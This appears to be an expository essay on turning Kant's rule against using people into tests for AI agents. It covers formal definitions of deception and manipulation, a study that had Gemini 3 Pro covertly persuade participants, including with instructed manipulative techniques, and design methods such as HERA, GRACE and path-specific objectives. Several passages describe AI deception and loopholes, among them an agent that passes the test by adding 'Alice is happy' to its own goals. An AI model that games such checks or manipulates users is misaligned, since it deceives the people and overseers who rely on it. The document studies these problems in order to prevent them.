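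The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which a salesperson threatens to reveal that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. Nearly everyone in the office already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads. She takes the threat for a bad joke and willingly gives him the leads. Some philosophers think that he still treats her merely as a means, while others think he has only revealed a bad attitude.

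If the test used the agent's own model of the situation instead of the true one, it would count against both men, because each believes that his lie or threat is necessary. That change would not help if Bob were sure that Alice would agree and lied only to avoid embarrassment. Korsgaard's objection would still apply, because Bob would still have made the decision for her.

### Threats and the options people would have had

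A robber points a gun at a man and demands his wallet. The man hands it over knowing what is happening, so the robbery passes the knowledge test.

O'Neill's requirement that the person could prevent the use by refusing suggests another intervention. If we set the man's agreement to false, the robber takes the wallet by force, so the man could not have prevented the use. But this test wouldn't catch a blackmailer who threatens to publish Alice's letters unless she pays $100. Alice can prevent the use, because the blackmailer gets nothing if she refuses, but she then faces a harm that he has created.

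The model therefore needs to include the options Alice would have had otherwise. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which gives a partly formal account of how AI systems can benefit or wrong people, treats coercion as making someone choose from a restricted set of options, either by force or by threatening to make them worse off if they choose anything else. How serious the coercion is depends on what is at stake for the person. Threats usually endanger something the person values, such as life or health, but someone can also coerce a person over a trivial matter like where to eat.

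Suppose publication would be as bad for Alice as losing $500. If the blackmailer had never approached her, she would have lost nothing. Now she must either pay $100 or refuse and lose the equivalent of $500, so even refusing leaves her worse off. A taxi driver who refuses a fare is no worse off than if the passenger had never appeared. This comparison distinguishes blackmail from the taxi ride without using the knowledge variable.

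What counts as "otherwise" is as open to dispute here as the default was in definitions of harm. A lifeguard might demand $100 before rescuing a drowning swimmer. If the swimmer refuses, he drowns, just as he would have if the beach had no lifeguard. He is worse off only compared with what would happen if the lifeguard did the job, so the modeller has to decide what the lifeguard owed him before the program can detect a threat. The comparison also fails to flag a rich man's offer to pay for a poor woman's children's schooling if she becomes his slave. Refusing leaves her no worse off than before, but her poverty pressures her to accept.

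### Deception as intentionally causing a false belief

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors defined deception for structural causal games, which are causal models containing the decisions and utilities of several agents. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

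1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Intention means roughly what it did earlier, that S would be content with some other policy if T's decision were certain anyway. Belief is also defined by behaviour. T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

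Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. One army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which, but its enemy doesn't. The army defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this and decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 if it escapes attack, plus 1 if it does what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak army's utilities are therefore:

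| Weak army's choice | Enemy attacks | Enemy does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because that would reveal its weakness. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3, so it defends with the intention of causing the enemy to hold back. The enemy acts as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the army is strong. The army doesn't share this belief, so all three conditions hold.

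The definition classifies Bob's promise as deception and, unlike the knowledge test, distinguishes concealment from lying. The hikers hide their plan but do not deceive the man they follow, because they give him no false belief that he acts on. Ann's friends do deceive her, so a program that forbade all deception would forbid the party.

Under the behavioural notion of belief, Korsgaard's lender, Alice, doesn't count as believing that Bob will repay her if she would have handed over the same money after learning the truth. Bob therefore doesn't count as deceiving her. The knowledge test has the same gap. A model that includes more of her decisions, such as whether she plans her rent around getting the money back, might close it.

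### Deception without intention

Other definitions avoid intention because it is hard to establish in an AI system. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts a definition from research on animal signals. Under this definition, a system deceives a human if the human registers something from the system and responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if a certain claim were true, but the claim is false. Withholding a signal can also count as deception. The benefit can be a higher reward in training. Requiring a benefit distinguishes deception from error.

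The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also requires that the system benefits or could benefit, and that the receiver's response is rational given what the receiver believes. But the survey compares the receiver's belief with what the system believes, not with the facts. The table applies each definition's conditions to the claim that Bob will repay the loan.

| Case | Ward and co-authors | *Alignment of Language Agents* | *AI Deception* |
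|---|---|---|---|
| Bob lies, and Alice lends because of the lie | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob lies, but Alice would have given him the money anyway | no | yes | yes |
| Bob expects to repay, but loses his job | no | yes | no |
| Bob lies, but wins the lottery and repays | no | no | yes |

The third row matters most for Kant's rule. The rule concerns the agent's own reasoning, so an honest borrower who loses his job has not used the lender merely as a means. A definition under which he counts as deceptive may still help engineers find false statements that benefit a system. The case in the last row would also be deception under the first two definitions if the claim were that Bob *intends* to repay.

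The survey separates deception from hallucination, in which a language model makes things up without any strategy. It treats a false signal as deceptive if the signal becomes more likely when it is more useful to the system, recurs in similar situations and changes what people do. Researchers can test all three conditions by experiment. But *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

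### Manipulation and a test on 10,101 people

People can manipulate one another without saying anything false, for example by flattery or guilt. *Alignment of Language Agents* calls a system's communication manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the system because of any of these:

- The message bypassed the human's rational deliberation.
- The human adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion.
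- The human faced a cost from the system for not doing what it said.

The last item covers the robber's threat, which definitions of deception miss. According to the paper, the definition may be too broad, since it can include a joke or a story with a plot twist.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes possible definitions of manipulation based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is the most closely tied to consent, because people can't consent to influence they are unaware of. It is hard to measure by asking people whether they are aware of the influence, since they may misunderstand how a system works or say yes merely because someone asked. Researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

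In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as their opinion of a policy or their preference between two invented food supplements. They then either talked to the model for at least five turns or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they rated their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

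The model always had the covert goal of moving the participant towards one option. In one condition the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and in the other they told it not to deceive. They used a second language model, which they had checked against human ratings, to look for eight such techniques in the public policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses when the first model was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal.

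More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model strengthened people's views more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions. In finance, the version told to manipulate strengthened views more often than the version with only a covert goal, and both did so more often than the cards. In health, the version with only a covert goal strengthened views less often than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs, and disparaging other groups correlated with more, but neither result shows causation.

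Under Kant's rule, a failed attempt to manipulate someone can still be wrong, so the number of manipulative techniques a model used matters even if they had no effect. But that number does not show whether the model's influence depended on people's ignorance. Akbulut and colleagues could test this by adding a group who know from the start which option the model is trying to promote. This would apply the knowledge intervention to real people, and any influence that remained would be easier to defend.

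### Formal accounts of consent

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, wrote that AI researchers had not studied consent, and that systems asked for it but had no way to represent or reason about it. In Singh's sketch of what a representation would need, the person consenting must communicate consent, act without coercion, hold true and complete relevant beliefs, be mentally fit and paying attention, and meet legal conditions such as age. The party receiving consent must not mislead or subjugate them.

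Some of these criteria correspond to the interventions above. Setting what the person knows checks for missing or false beliefs, and comparing their options checks for coercion, but neither checks mental fitness. If a man is too drunk to understand an operation, a program can set *knows* to true and find that he would still sign the form, but his signature would not be valid consent.

*A Formal Treatment of Contract Signature* (2020) formalizes a narrower notion in a modal logic, where signing a text links a party to the terms it assents to. Two parties have a contract only if both assent to its terms. This helps determine when an agreement exists, but the formula for mutual assent doesn't represent either party's reasons for signing.

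Singh also cites a distinction between acting without a person's consent, which is wrongdoing, and acting without believing that they consent, which is culpability. An agent that reasonably but mistakenly believes a patient has agreed to surgery does wrong without being culpable. To avoid such mistakes, an agent needs rules for when to ask for consent and what to accept as an answer. Singh notes that most work on consent instead examines possible violations after the fact, as a court does. Singh asks whether even clear consent is right when the person giving it is desperate, as the poor woman may be.

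## Running the test before an agent acts

Suppose a household robot could give Alice flowers to please Celia, and its program has to check this idea before acting. The program must perceive the situation, list the robot's options, build a causal model of each, test each model against a rule, and choose among the options that pass. The HERA library does the testing. It reads a model from a file and checks whether the formula for an ethical principle is true in it. In HERA's format, the flowers case looks like this:

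```
{
 "actions": ["give_flowers"],
 "background": [],
 "consequences": ["alice_happy", "celia_happy"],
 "patients": ["Robot", "Alice", "Celia"],
 "mechanisms": {"alice_happy": "give_flowers",
                "celia_happy": "alice_happy"},
 "affects": {"give_flowers": [],
             "alice_happy": [["Alice", "+"]],
             "celia_happy": [["Celia", "+"]]},
 "goals": {"give_flowers": ["celia_happy"]}
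}
```

The "mechanisms" are the structural equations. A programmer loads the file, sets *give_flowers* to true, and checks whether the action treats Alice as a means under Reading 1 (yes), treats her as an end (no), and passes the test (no). Lindner and Bentzen published a similar session for Bob's suicide, with the same three results.

People have to supply everything in the file. HERA cannot detect or infer that Alice is in the room, that she likes flowers or why the robot is giving them to her. The developers still maintain the HERA library in Python and Prolog, and the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Part II* lists tutorials for the library's Kantian models and for plans.

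Lindner and colleagues connected HERA to a humanoid robot called IMMANUEL, which discussed moral dilemmas with people. The robot had a store of causal models, a set of principles, and a database of gestures and sentence patterns. After HERA produced a verdict, the robot announced it and explained which condition the action violated, for example by saying that a lie would be a bad means. The researchers report that talking to the robot helped some people become aware of their own moral views. But IMMANUEL only gave verdicts on cases its makers had modelled beforehand.

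HERA can apply several principles to the same case. One is the Pareto principle, which forbids an option if another is better in some respect and worse in none. The table gives the published verdicts on three earlier cases.

| Option | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: throw the switch | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Trolley: refrain | forbidden | not applicable | permitted |
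| Boat: throw the heaviest man overboard | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Boat: refrain | forbidden | not applicable | forbidden |
| Mr. Smith: lie to him | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Mr. Smith: refrain | forbidden | not applicable | permitted |

Lindner and colleagues suggest that more people may accept a plan that satisfies several principles, and that a robot could hesitate and ask for advice when the principles disagree. With these three principles, such a robot would ask before telling Mr. Smith a lie for his own good, but would throw a man into the sea without asking. Agreement between principles is therefore weak evidence that an act is right, especially when they all rely on the same model.

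### Checking a whole plan

Most useful tasks take several steps, and judging each step separately can give the wrong answer. For example, a utilitarian rule applied one step at a time would forbid a small sacrifice now that makes a large benefit possible later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore tests complete plans. Its models contain facts, actions that change the facts, and events that happen at set times whatever the agent does, such as a trolley moving forward.

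To find out whether a harm is a means to the goal, the program deletes the harmful effect from some of the actions in the plan, runs the altered plan, and checks whether the goal is still achieved. It has to try different combinations of actions. Suppose an agent turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The object stays visible if we delete the light from only one action, but not if we delete it from both. Now suppose an agent presses a toggle switch twice. Deleting the effects of both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, so the program has to delete the effect of just one to show that the presses matter.

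This method handles redundant causes only when they produce the same fact. When the agent pushes Dora and Emil into the machine, "Dora is hit" and "Emil is hit" are separate facts. Deleting either one still leaves the machine jammed, so neither harm counts as a means.

The tests for harm also check only the final state. A plan that breaks a man's arm and heals it before the last step would pass, unless the modeller adds a fact such as "he has been hurt" that stays true from then on. A Kantian test for plans would need a similar permanent fact to record that someone has been used, because later kindness does not undo that. It would also need a list of whom each fact affects, which these planning models do not have.

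Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, built a system that lets a person challenge a plan. In their example, a care robot plans to lie to an old man called Frank to make him exercise, and a supervisor suggests begging him instead. The system makes the planner produce a plan that includes begging, tests both plans, and explains that the original fails because lying is bad. This helps the supervisor compare the plans, but the explanation only repeats a value that the modeller entered for lying.

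### Following events through time

Another approach describes how events lead to one another. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, criticize an earlier program in which the modeller had labelled each killing as intentional or not. They instead describe the world without ethical terms and add the moral rules separately.

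Their trolley model divides the tracks into numbered sections. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one is on section 3 of the side track, and another is on a bridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the person on the bridge. After that, events happen automatically when their conditions hold. The train moves from section to section until it hits someone, which stops it. The same description therefore covers both the switch and the push, and the program can work out how each saves the five.

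In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022) continue this work with an "ethical supervisor", a module that checks an agent's actions. They warn against two shortcuts. One is to model the man's death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, as if the agent had shot him. The other is to compare the world before and after the act and attribute every change to the agent, which blames the agent even if a hitman shot one of the people before the trolley turned. They prefer to model the lever as only moving the trolley, and to trace what follows with a version of the NESS definition.

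Berreby and colleagues allow only one automatic event at a time, but Sarmiento and colleagues allow several. This matters in their example of two factories on a lake, each run by an automated agent, one making loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines. Waste from either factory is enough to leave a village without drinking water, because the medicine factory's treatment plant has broken down. If both factories start production at once, both cause the water shortage. If the medicine factory starts a few hours later, only the loudspeaker factory causes it.

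These verdicts are reasonable in hindsight, but they create a loophole for an agent that checks its actions in advance. The medicine factory's agent could avoid causing the shortage by waiting for the other factory to pollute the lake. Its waste would still double the pollution, which might take longer to clear, but the test would register that only if the model included how long the shortage lasts.

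### What the checks cost

The but-for test takes little computation. To apply Reading 1 to an action with 100 possible consequences, a program has to solve the model about 100 times, changing one event each time. But the test misses cases like Dora and Emil's. To apply a definition that catches such cases, a program has to search through combinations of events, and the number of combinations can double with every event added.

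Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case. A problem is in the class NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take a very long search. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. At the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy", the next step up in difficulty, even checking a proposed solution can require a long search.

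Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report that under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-complete if every variable is true or false, and complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if variables can have more values. They proved that under the updated definition, it is complete for a class of problems that each combine two second-level problems. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) reports that under Halpern's modified definition, it is NP-complete for true-or-false models. Under that definition, the problem is easy for fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show which combinations of failures break a system. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on both the definition and the kind of model.

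Lindner and colleagues worked out the cost of each rule for plans:

| Rule | What would make a plan fail | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| No action bad in itself | a bad action in the plan | low: one pass through the plan |
| Do no harm | some set of steps whose omission would avoid a harm | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means; double effect | for harm as a means, some set of deleted effects that would make the goal fail | co-NP-complete |
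| Utilitarian | any possible plan with a better result | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian: cause no avoidable harm and allow none | any possible plan that avoids one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |

For a co-NP-complete rule, one counterexample proves that a plan fails, but proving that it passes may mean checking every combination of steps that could be left out. A plan with 60 steps has more than a billion billion such combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need over 36 years. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be even harder, because the program has to consider plans that nobody has proposed. These are worst cases, though, and a good search program can often skip most of the combinations.

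Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention requires a similar amount of computation, because it involves searching for the smallest set of outcomes that explains an action. With 10 outcomes to choose from, there are 1,023 possible sets, and with 30 there are over a billion. The search stays manageable if the modeller can limit it to a small fixed number of relevant outcomes, but then the agent cannot, under this definition, intend any outcome that was left out.

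In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), the philosopher Jakob Stenseke analysed how much computation consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics require. He uses a salad bar to show how a problem can become too hard to compute. Choosing each ingredient you like is quick, but pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may be delicious separately and horrible together. To find the best salad from 30 ingredients, you would have to consider 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take 34 years at one per second. Stenseke finds that most problems set by moral theories are intractable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

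This computational difficulty is a good argument against promising a machine that always finds the right action. It is not a reason to prefer people to machines, since people face the same problems with less computing power. It also favours rules that forbid particular acts over rules that require the best outcome, because checking one act is usually easier than comparing every possible plan. The Kantian test has this advantage, but the meritorious principle, which requires the agent to help as many people as it can, loses it once the agent has to search through plans.

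### Where the model comes from

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that having to build causal models by hand limits HERA. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, tried learning them from data instead. Their system learns how likely each combination of circumstances, decisions and outcomes is, estimates what the decision-makers valued, and then calculates the degree of blameworthiness as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it.

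Logical constraints keep the calculation manageable by ruling out impossible combinations, such as a patient dying during diagnosis and surviving treatment. In the three domains studied, they left only 52 of 4,096 combinations, 4,800 of about 2.1 million, and 180 of about 8.4 million.

For one domain, Hammond and Belle asked people about trolley problems with a switch that works 60 per cent of the time. Participants could also choose to push whoever was on the side track in front of the train, which would stop it 80 per cent of the time, or to sacrifice themselves, which would certainly save everyone else. The learned model's most likely choice matched the majority's in all 30 situations. With five people on the main track and one on the side track, the model gave throwing the switch a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths compared with doing nothing. The overall blameworthiness of throwing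 the switch was 0.307, because self-sacrifice would have been more reliable.

The system depends on strong assumptions. The recorded circumstances must include everything that directly influences the decision, or the program may mistake a correlation for a cause. The system also assumes that people choose an option more often the more they value its expected results. Hammond and Belle compared how often over 1,000 players of a management game used each strategy with how happy the players were afterwards, and found no clear sign of this pattern. They suggest that players may have misreported their strategies, or that the strategies made little difference to the results.

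People still have to choose the variables and write the constraints. Even a perfect model of this kind would not show who is being used, because an agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome is the same whether the outcome is a means or a side effect.

A language model could write a HERA file from an ordinary description of a situation. A program could then check that the file has no cycles and that every consequence has an equation. It could not check that the file lists the agent's real goals or assigns the harm to the death rather than to the pull. Researchers could test for such errors by describing the same situation in several ways and seeing whether the verdict changes. An agent that writes its own file can also pass the Kantian test just by adding "Alice is happy" to its goals.

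### A module of reasons around an agent

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), researchers mainly at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence propose putting the moral check outside the agent. GRACE has three modules:

- The Moral Module uses explicit reasons to work out which types of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action that serves its goals.
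- The Guard blocks the action if it does not belong to a permissible type.

A Moral Advisor, such as a person or an expert committee, corrects the agent's mistakes by saying what it should have done and why. The Moral Module stores each reason as a rule that other rules can override. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist, which starts with rules to protect private data and to follow patients' wishes. The second rule takes priority over the first, so a patient can allow the therapist to share private data.

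A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the therapist keeps it private and does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable harm. The Moral Module adds a rule to report such harms and ranks it above privacy.

If the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with the rule about wishes, and neither takes priority. The Moral Module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting the patient's wish, and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module. If that module chooses to report and proposes calling a number that does not belong to an emergency service, the Guard can block the call.

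The design makes it easy to see which rule produced a decision and to change that rule. But in the conflict over the patient's wish, the part of the system that pursues goals has to settle a moral question, although GRACE is meant to keep moral decisions separate from the pursuit of goals. A safer version could refer unranked conflicts to the Moral Advisor when there is time. Learning from corrections is also risky, because in the first case the patient may already have hurt himself by the time the Advisor objects.

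GRACE does not replace causal models, because the Guard has to predict whether dialling a number will report the danger, and a rule against using people would need a test of what counts as using them. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept programs, one for language models, but have not yet measured how reliably the full system follows its rules or how much it slows an agent down.

### Deriving duties to prevent harm

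Nobody can write down every reason an agent might need. In *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment* (Muskalla, 2025), Yannic Muskalla, one of the researchers behind GRACE, shows how a program could derive some of them from a causal model. In his example, a dam upstream of a village shows signs of weakness:

- burst := weak and otherFactors
- danger := burst

The agent has one rule, which is to rescue the villagers if they are in danger. By itself, this rule gives the agent nothing to do until the dam has burst. Muskalla's method adds a rule to reinforce the dam if it is weak, because three conditions hold:

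1. The weakness is an actual cause of the danger. If *weak* becomes false, so does *danger*.
2. Reinforcing the dam would prevent the danger.
3. The rescue aims to end the danger.

Without the second condition, the weak dam would count as a reason to go fishing. The third condition excludes rules such as telling a self-driving car to slow down when children are nearby. Slowing down isn't meant to make the children leave, so the rule gives the car no duty to keep children away from roads. A program can check the third condition by adding a variable for a later time and testing whether the villagers are still in danger after the rescue.

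The method gives an agent useful foresight from a single rule, but its first condition is too strict because it requires the weakness to be an actual cause of the danger. If *otherFactors* is false, the dam will hold, so the method produces no duty to repair it. A sensible engineer who did not know the dam would hold would repair it anyway. Muskalla says that future work should use probabilities and that the method presupposes a correct causal model.

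A derived duty also doesn't determine how the agent may carry it out. All three conditions still hold even if the only way to reinforce the dam in time is to force passers-by to carry stones. Muskalla notes that other reasons can outweigh a derived one, so the agent would also need to run its test for using people on the new duty.

### When every option fails

Some rules leave an agent with no permitted option. In the trolley case, the Asimovian rule forbids pulling the lever, because the man's death is avoidable, and forbids doing nothing, because the five deaths are avoidable too. Lindner and colleagues show that no plan satisfies this rule in the ordinary trolley case or in the version where the agent pushes a man off a bridge.

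A designer could make doing nothing the automatic fallback, as HERA's models in effect do. But doing nothing isn't always safe, as the AI therapist's silence shows, and some machines can't do nothing: a car travelling at speed will hit something even if its program stops selecting actions.

Asking a person is better when there is time, but the self-driving car that steered into the safety fence could not wait for its driver. One approach, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to 2016 work by Louise Dennis and others, is to choose the plan whose worst violation is least serious. This always gives an answer, but someone has to rank the violations beforehand.

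The Kantian test provides no such ranking, because it checks only whether an action uses someone. A designer might count the people each option uses, but then an agent would use one person to avoid using two, which Kant's ban does not allow. A designer might stay more faithful to Kant by keeping the verdict that every option is wrong and using a separate rule for emergencies. The agent could then report that it had acted under the emergency rule, so people could ask whether its designers should have kept it out of that situation.

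### When someone might be used

More often, an agent is unsure whether an option uses anyone. Lindner and colleagues' measure of "belief in permissibility" adds up the probabilities of the models in which a principle permits an action. They developed it for uncertainty about values. In their example, a robot can bake a cake or kill three people and doesn't know whether people consider cakes or deaths good. Under the principle of double effect, it starts with a belief of 0.5 that each action is permissible. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, its belief rises to 0.8 for baking and falls to 0.2 for killing.

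The same sum works for uncertainty about causes, which they left to future work. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that the side track is ordinary, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it loops back, in which case the man's body would save the five. The Kantian test under Reading 1 permits pulling the lever only if the track is ordinary, so the agent's belief in permissibility is 0.95. This leaves open whether 0.95 is high enough for the agent to act.

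If the agent requires certainty that an act will use no one, it can do almost nothing, because nearly every act has some small chance of using someone. If it requires only 99 per cent confidence, it could perform 100 acts that each have a 1 per cent chance of using someone. If those chances are independent, it is 63 per cent likely to use at least one person. The same 100 acts would fail the test as a single plan, so the result depends on how the agent divides up its work.

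Designers could also give the agent a penalty for using a person. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, by Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), specifies an agent that weights moral principles by how relevant they are in each situation and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the penalty for using someone is 50, and take the earlier utilities of −1.1 for pulling the lever and −5 for not pulling. With a 5 per cent chance of a loop, pulling scores −1.1 − 0.05 × 50 = −3.6, so the agent pulls. If it is certain of the loop, pulling scores −51.1 and it refrains. These choices seem sensible, but the ban is no longer absolute, because with 52 people on the main track the agent would knowingly use the man to stop the trolley.

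An agent could instead ask what it intends, since Kant's rule concerns the agent's own reasoning. But under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent that is 97 per cent sure it needs the man's body to stop the trolley surprisingly does not count as intending to hit him. It would count only if not pulling were at least as good as pulling when the trolley was certain to hit him either way. In that case, not pulling would leave all six dead on an ordinary track and only him dead on a loop, for an expected utility of −6 + 5p, where p is the probability that the track loops. Pulling has an expected utility of −1.1, so p would have to be at least 0.98.

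Ward and colleagues' revised definition does better because it considers each context separately. We can guarantee that the five live if the track is ordinary and that the trolley hits the man if it loops. Not pulling then scores −p, which is always better than the −1.1 for pulling. Without the guarantee about the man, not pulling scores −5p, so the agent would still be content not to pull only if p is 0.22 or less. Above that, the guarantee is necessary, and the agent intends to hit him if the track loops. A Kantian agent could use this definition to decide when a risk of using someone becomes part of its plan, but the 22 per cent threshold depends on the number of lives at stake. With 50 people on the main track, it falls to about 2 per cent.

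## Training agents not to use people

The checks described so far block some of the ways an agent can reach its goals, without changing the goals themselves. Designers could instead train the agent so that it gains nothing by using people. Such an agent would have no reason to look for loopholes in a rule, such as adding "Alice is happy" to its list of goals.

### When an agent gains by changing someone

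Suppose a program chooses posts for a social media user and gets a reward for every click. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent this situation with a diagram in which posts lead to clicks along two paths:

```
posts → clicks
posts → opinions → clicks
```

Some posts get clicks because they suit the opinions a user already has. Others change the user's opinions in a way that makes clicks easier to get. For example, it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

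An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the agent's effect on that variable matters to its reward. To test for one, we take an optimal policy and give the variable the value it would have had under a different action, keeping everything else the same. If this changes the expected reward for every optimal policy, the agent has the incentive.

Suppose the program can show varied posts, which leave the user's opinions moderate, or angry posts, which make them extreme. The table gives invented click counts.

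| | Moderate opinions | Extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Varied posts | 40 | 20 |
| Angry posts | 30 | 60 |

A program chooses posts to maximize a user's clicks. Varied posts get 40 clicks and angry posts get 60, so the program shows angry posts. If the user saw the angry posts but held the moderate opinions that varied posts would have produced, the clicks would fall from 60 to 30. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

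Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the variable to the agent's reward. This test is much like the one for possible intentions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the program can't change them, so it has no incentive to try. The test needs no numbers, but this also means it can't distinguish a strong incentive from a weak one.

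One proposal is to reward the program for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model would predict what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions, so changing those opinions would not increase the program's reward. The prediction must exclude the effects of earlier posts. One way to do this is to train the model on how many clicks each post would get if the program offered it on its own.

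### Cutting the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. Few people would want an engineer to write down which beliefs a program should encourage, so the method removes the program's reason to influence them at all. It has four steps:

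1. Choose a default way of acting that the designers trust.
2. Estimate what values the delicate variables would have under that default.
3. Calculate the reward for each possible action as if the delicate variables had those values.
4. Train the agent to maximize this reward, which is its path-specific objective.

If the default in the recommender example is to show varied posts, the user's opinions stay moderate and only the first column of the table counts. In that column, varied posts get 40 clicks and angry posts get 30, so the program shows varied posts. If the default is to show angry posts, only the second column counts and the program keeps showing angry posts. When designers can't simulate a default policy, Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating how the delicate variables usually change, or holding them at their starting values.

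In another example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can clear the way only by pushing the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so. If we calculate the reward as if the person were always on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

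Under Kerstein's definition, barging someone out of the way doesn't count as using them, because the agent gains nothing from their presence. The path-specific objective still removes the incentive to barge, because it excludes every gain that comes from changing the person's position. Lindner and Bentzen's Reading 1 is equally broad. But the objective also gives the agent no reason to pull the person out of the river, so it omits the part of Kant's rule that requires people to help one another.

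Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more likely to return after clicking and more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but let the program build loyalty through good service. During training, copies of the most successful neural networks periodically replaced the least successful ones.

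Users' preferences changed more slowly when the researchers scored the networks with a path-specific objective, whichever of the three methods they used to estimate the delicate variables. The objective caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Preferences still changed, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

### Side effects and consent

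The trolley case shows how the method separates a means from a side effect. Suppose, as before, that each death has a utility of −1 and pulling the lever −0.1. The delicate variable is whether the trolley hits the man on the side track, and the default is not to pull. The table compares the ordinary reward with two path-specific rewards, one that excludes every effect of hitting the man and one that excludes only the effect on whether the trolley stops.

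| Track and action | Ordinary reward | Ignoring every effect of the hit | Ignoring only that the hit stops the trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary track, pull | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Ordinary track, do not pull | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Loop, pull | −1.1 | −5.1 | −6.1 |
| Loop, do not pull | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Under either path-specific reward, the agent pulls the lever on the ordinary track and refrains on the loop. But a reward that leaves out every effect of the hit also leaves out the man's death, so the agent would kill ten people on a side track to save one on the main track. The reward in the last column avoids this because the agent still loses utility when the man dies. The general definition of a path-specific objective lets designers choose which arrows to cut, but the method for delicate variables cuts every path from the action to the variable.

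Removing a causal path that runs through someone's decision causes a different problem. In Sahbane and colleagues' war game, a weak army pretends to be strong so that its enemy won't attack. To prevent this deception, they removed the army's influence on the enemy's decision during training. Retreating is worth 1 more than defending whether or not the enemy attacks, so the weak army learns to retreat, which reveals its weakness.

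But a robot that needs a taxi also has to influence someone's decision. If its designers cut the causal path through the driver's decision, the robot gains nothing by hailing the taxi, even if it would pay the full fare. To allow for consent, the designers would have to remove gains that come from the driver's false beliefs but keep gains that come from the driver's informed choices.

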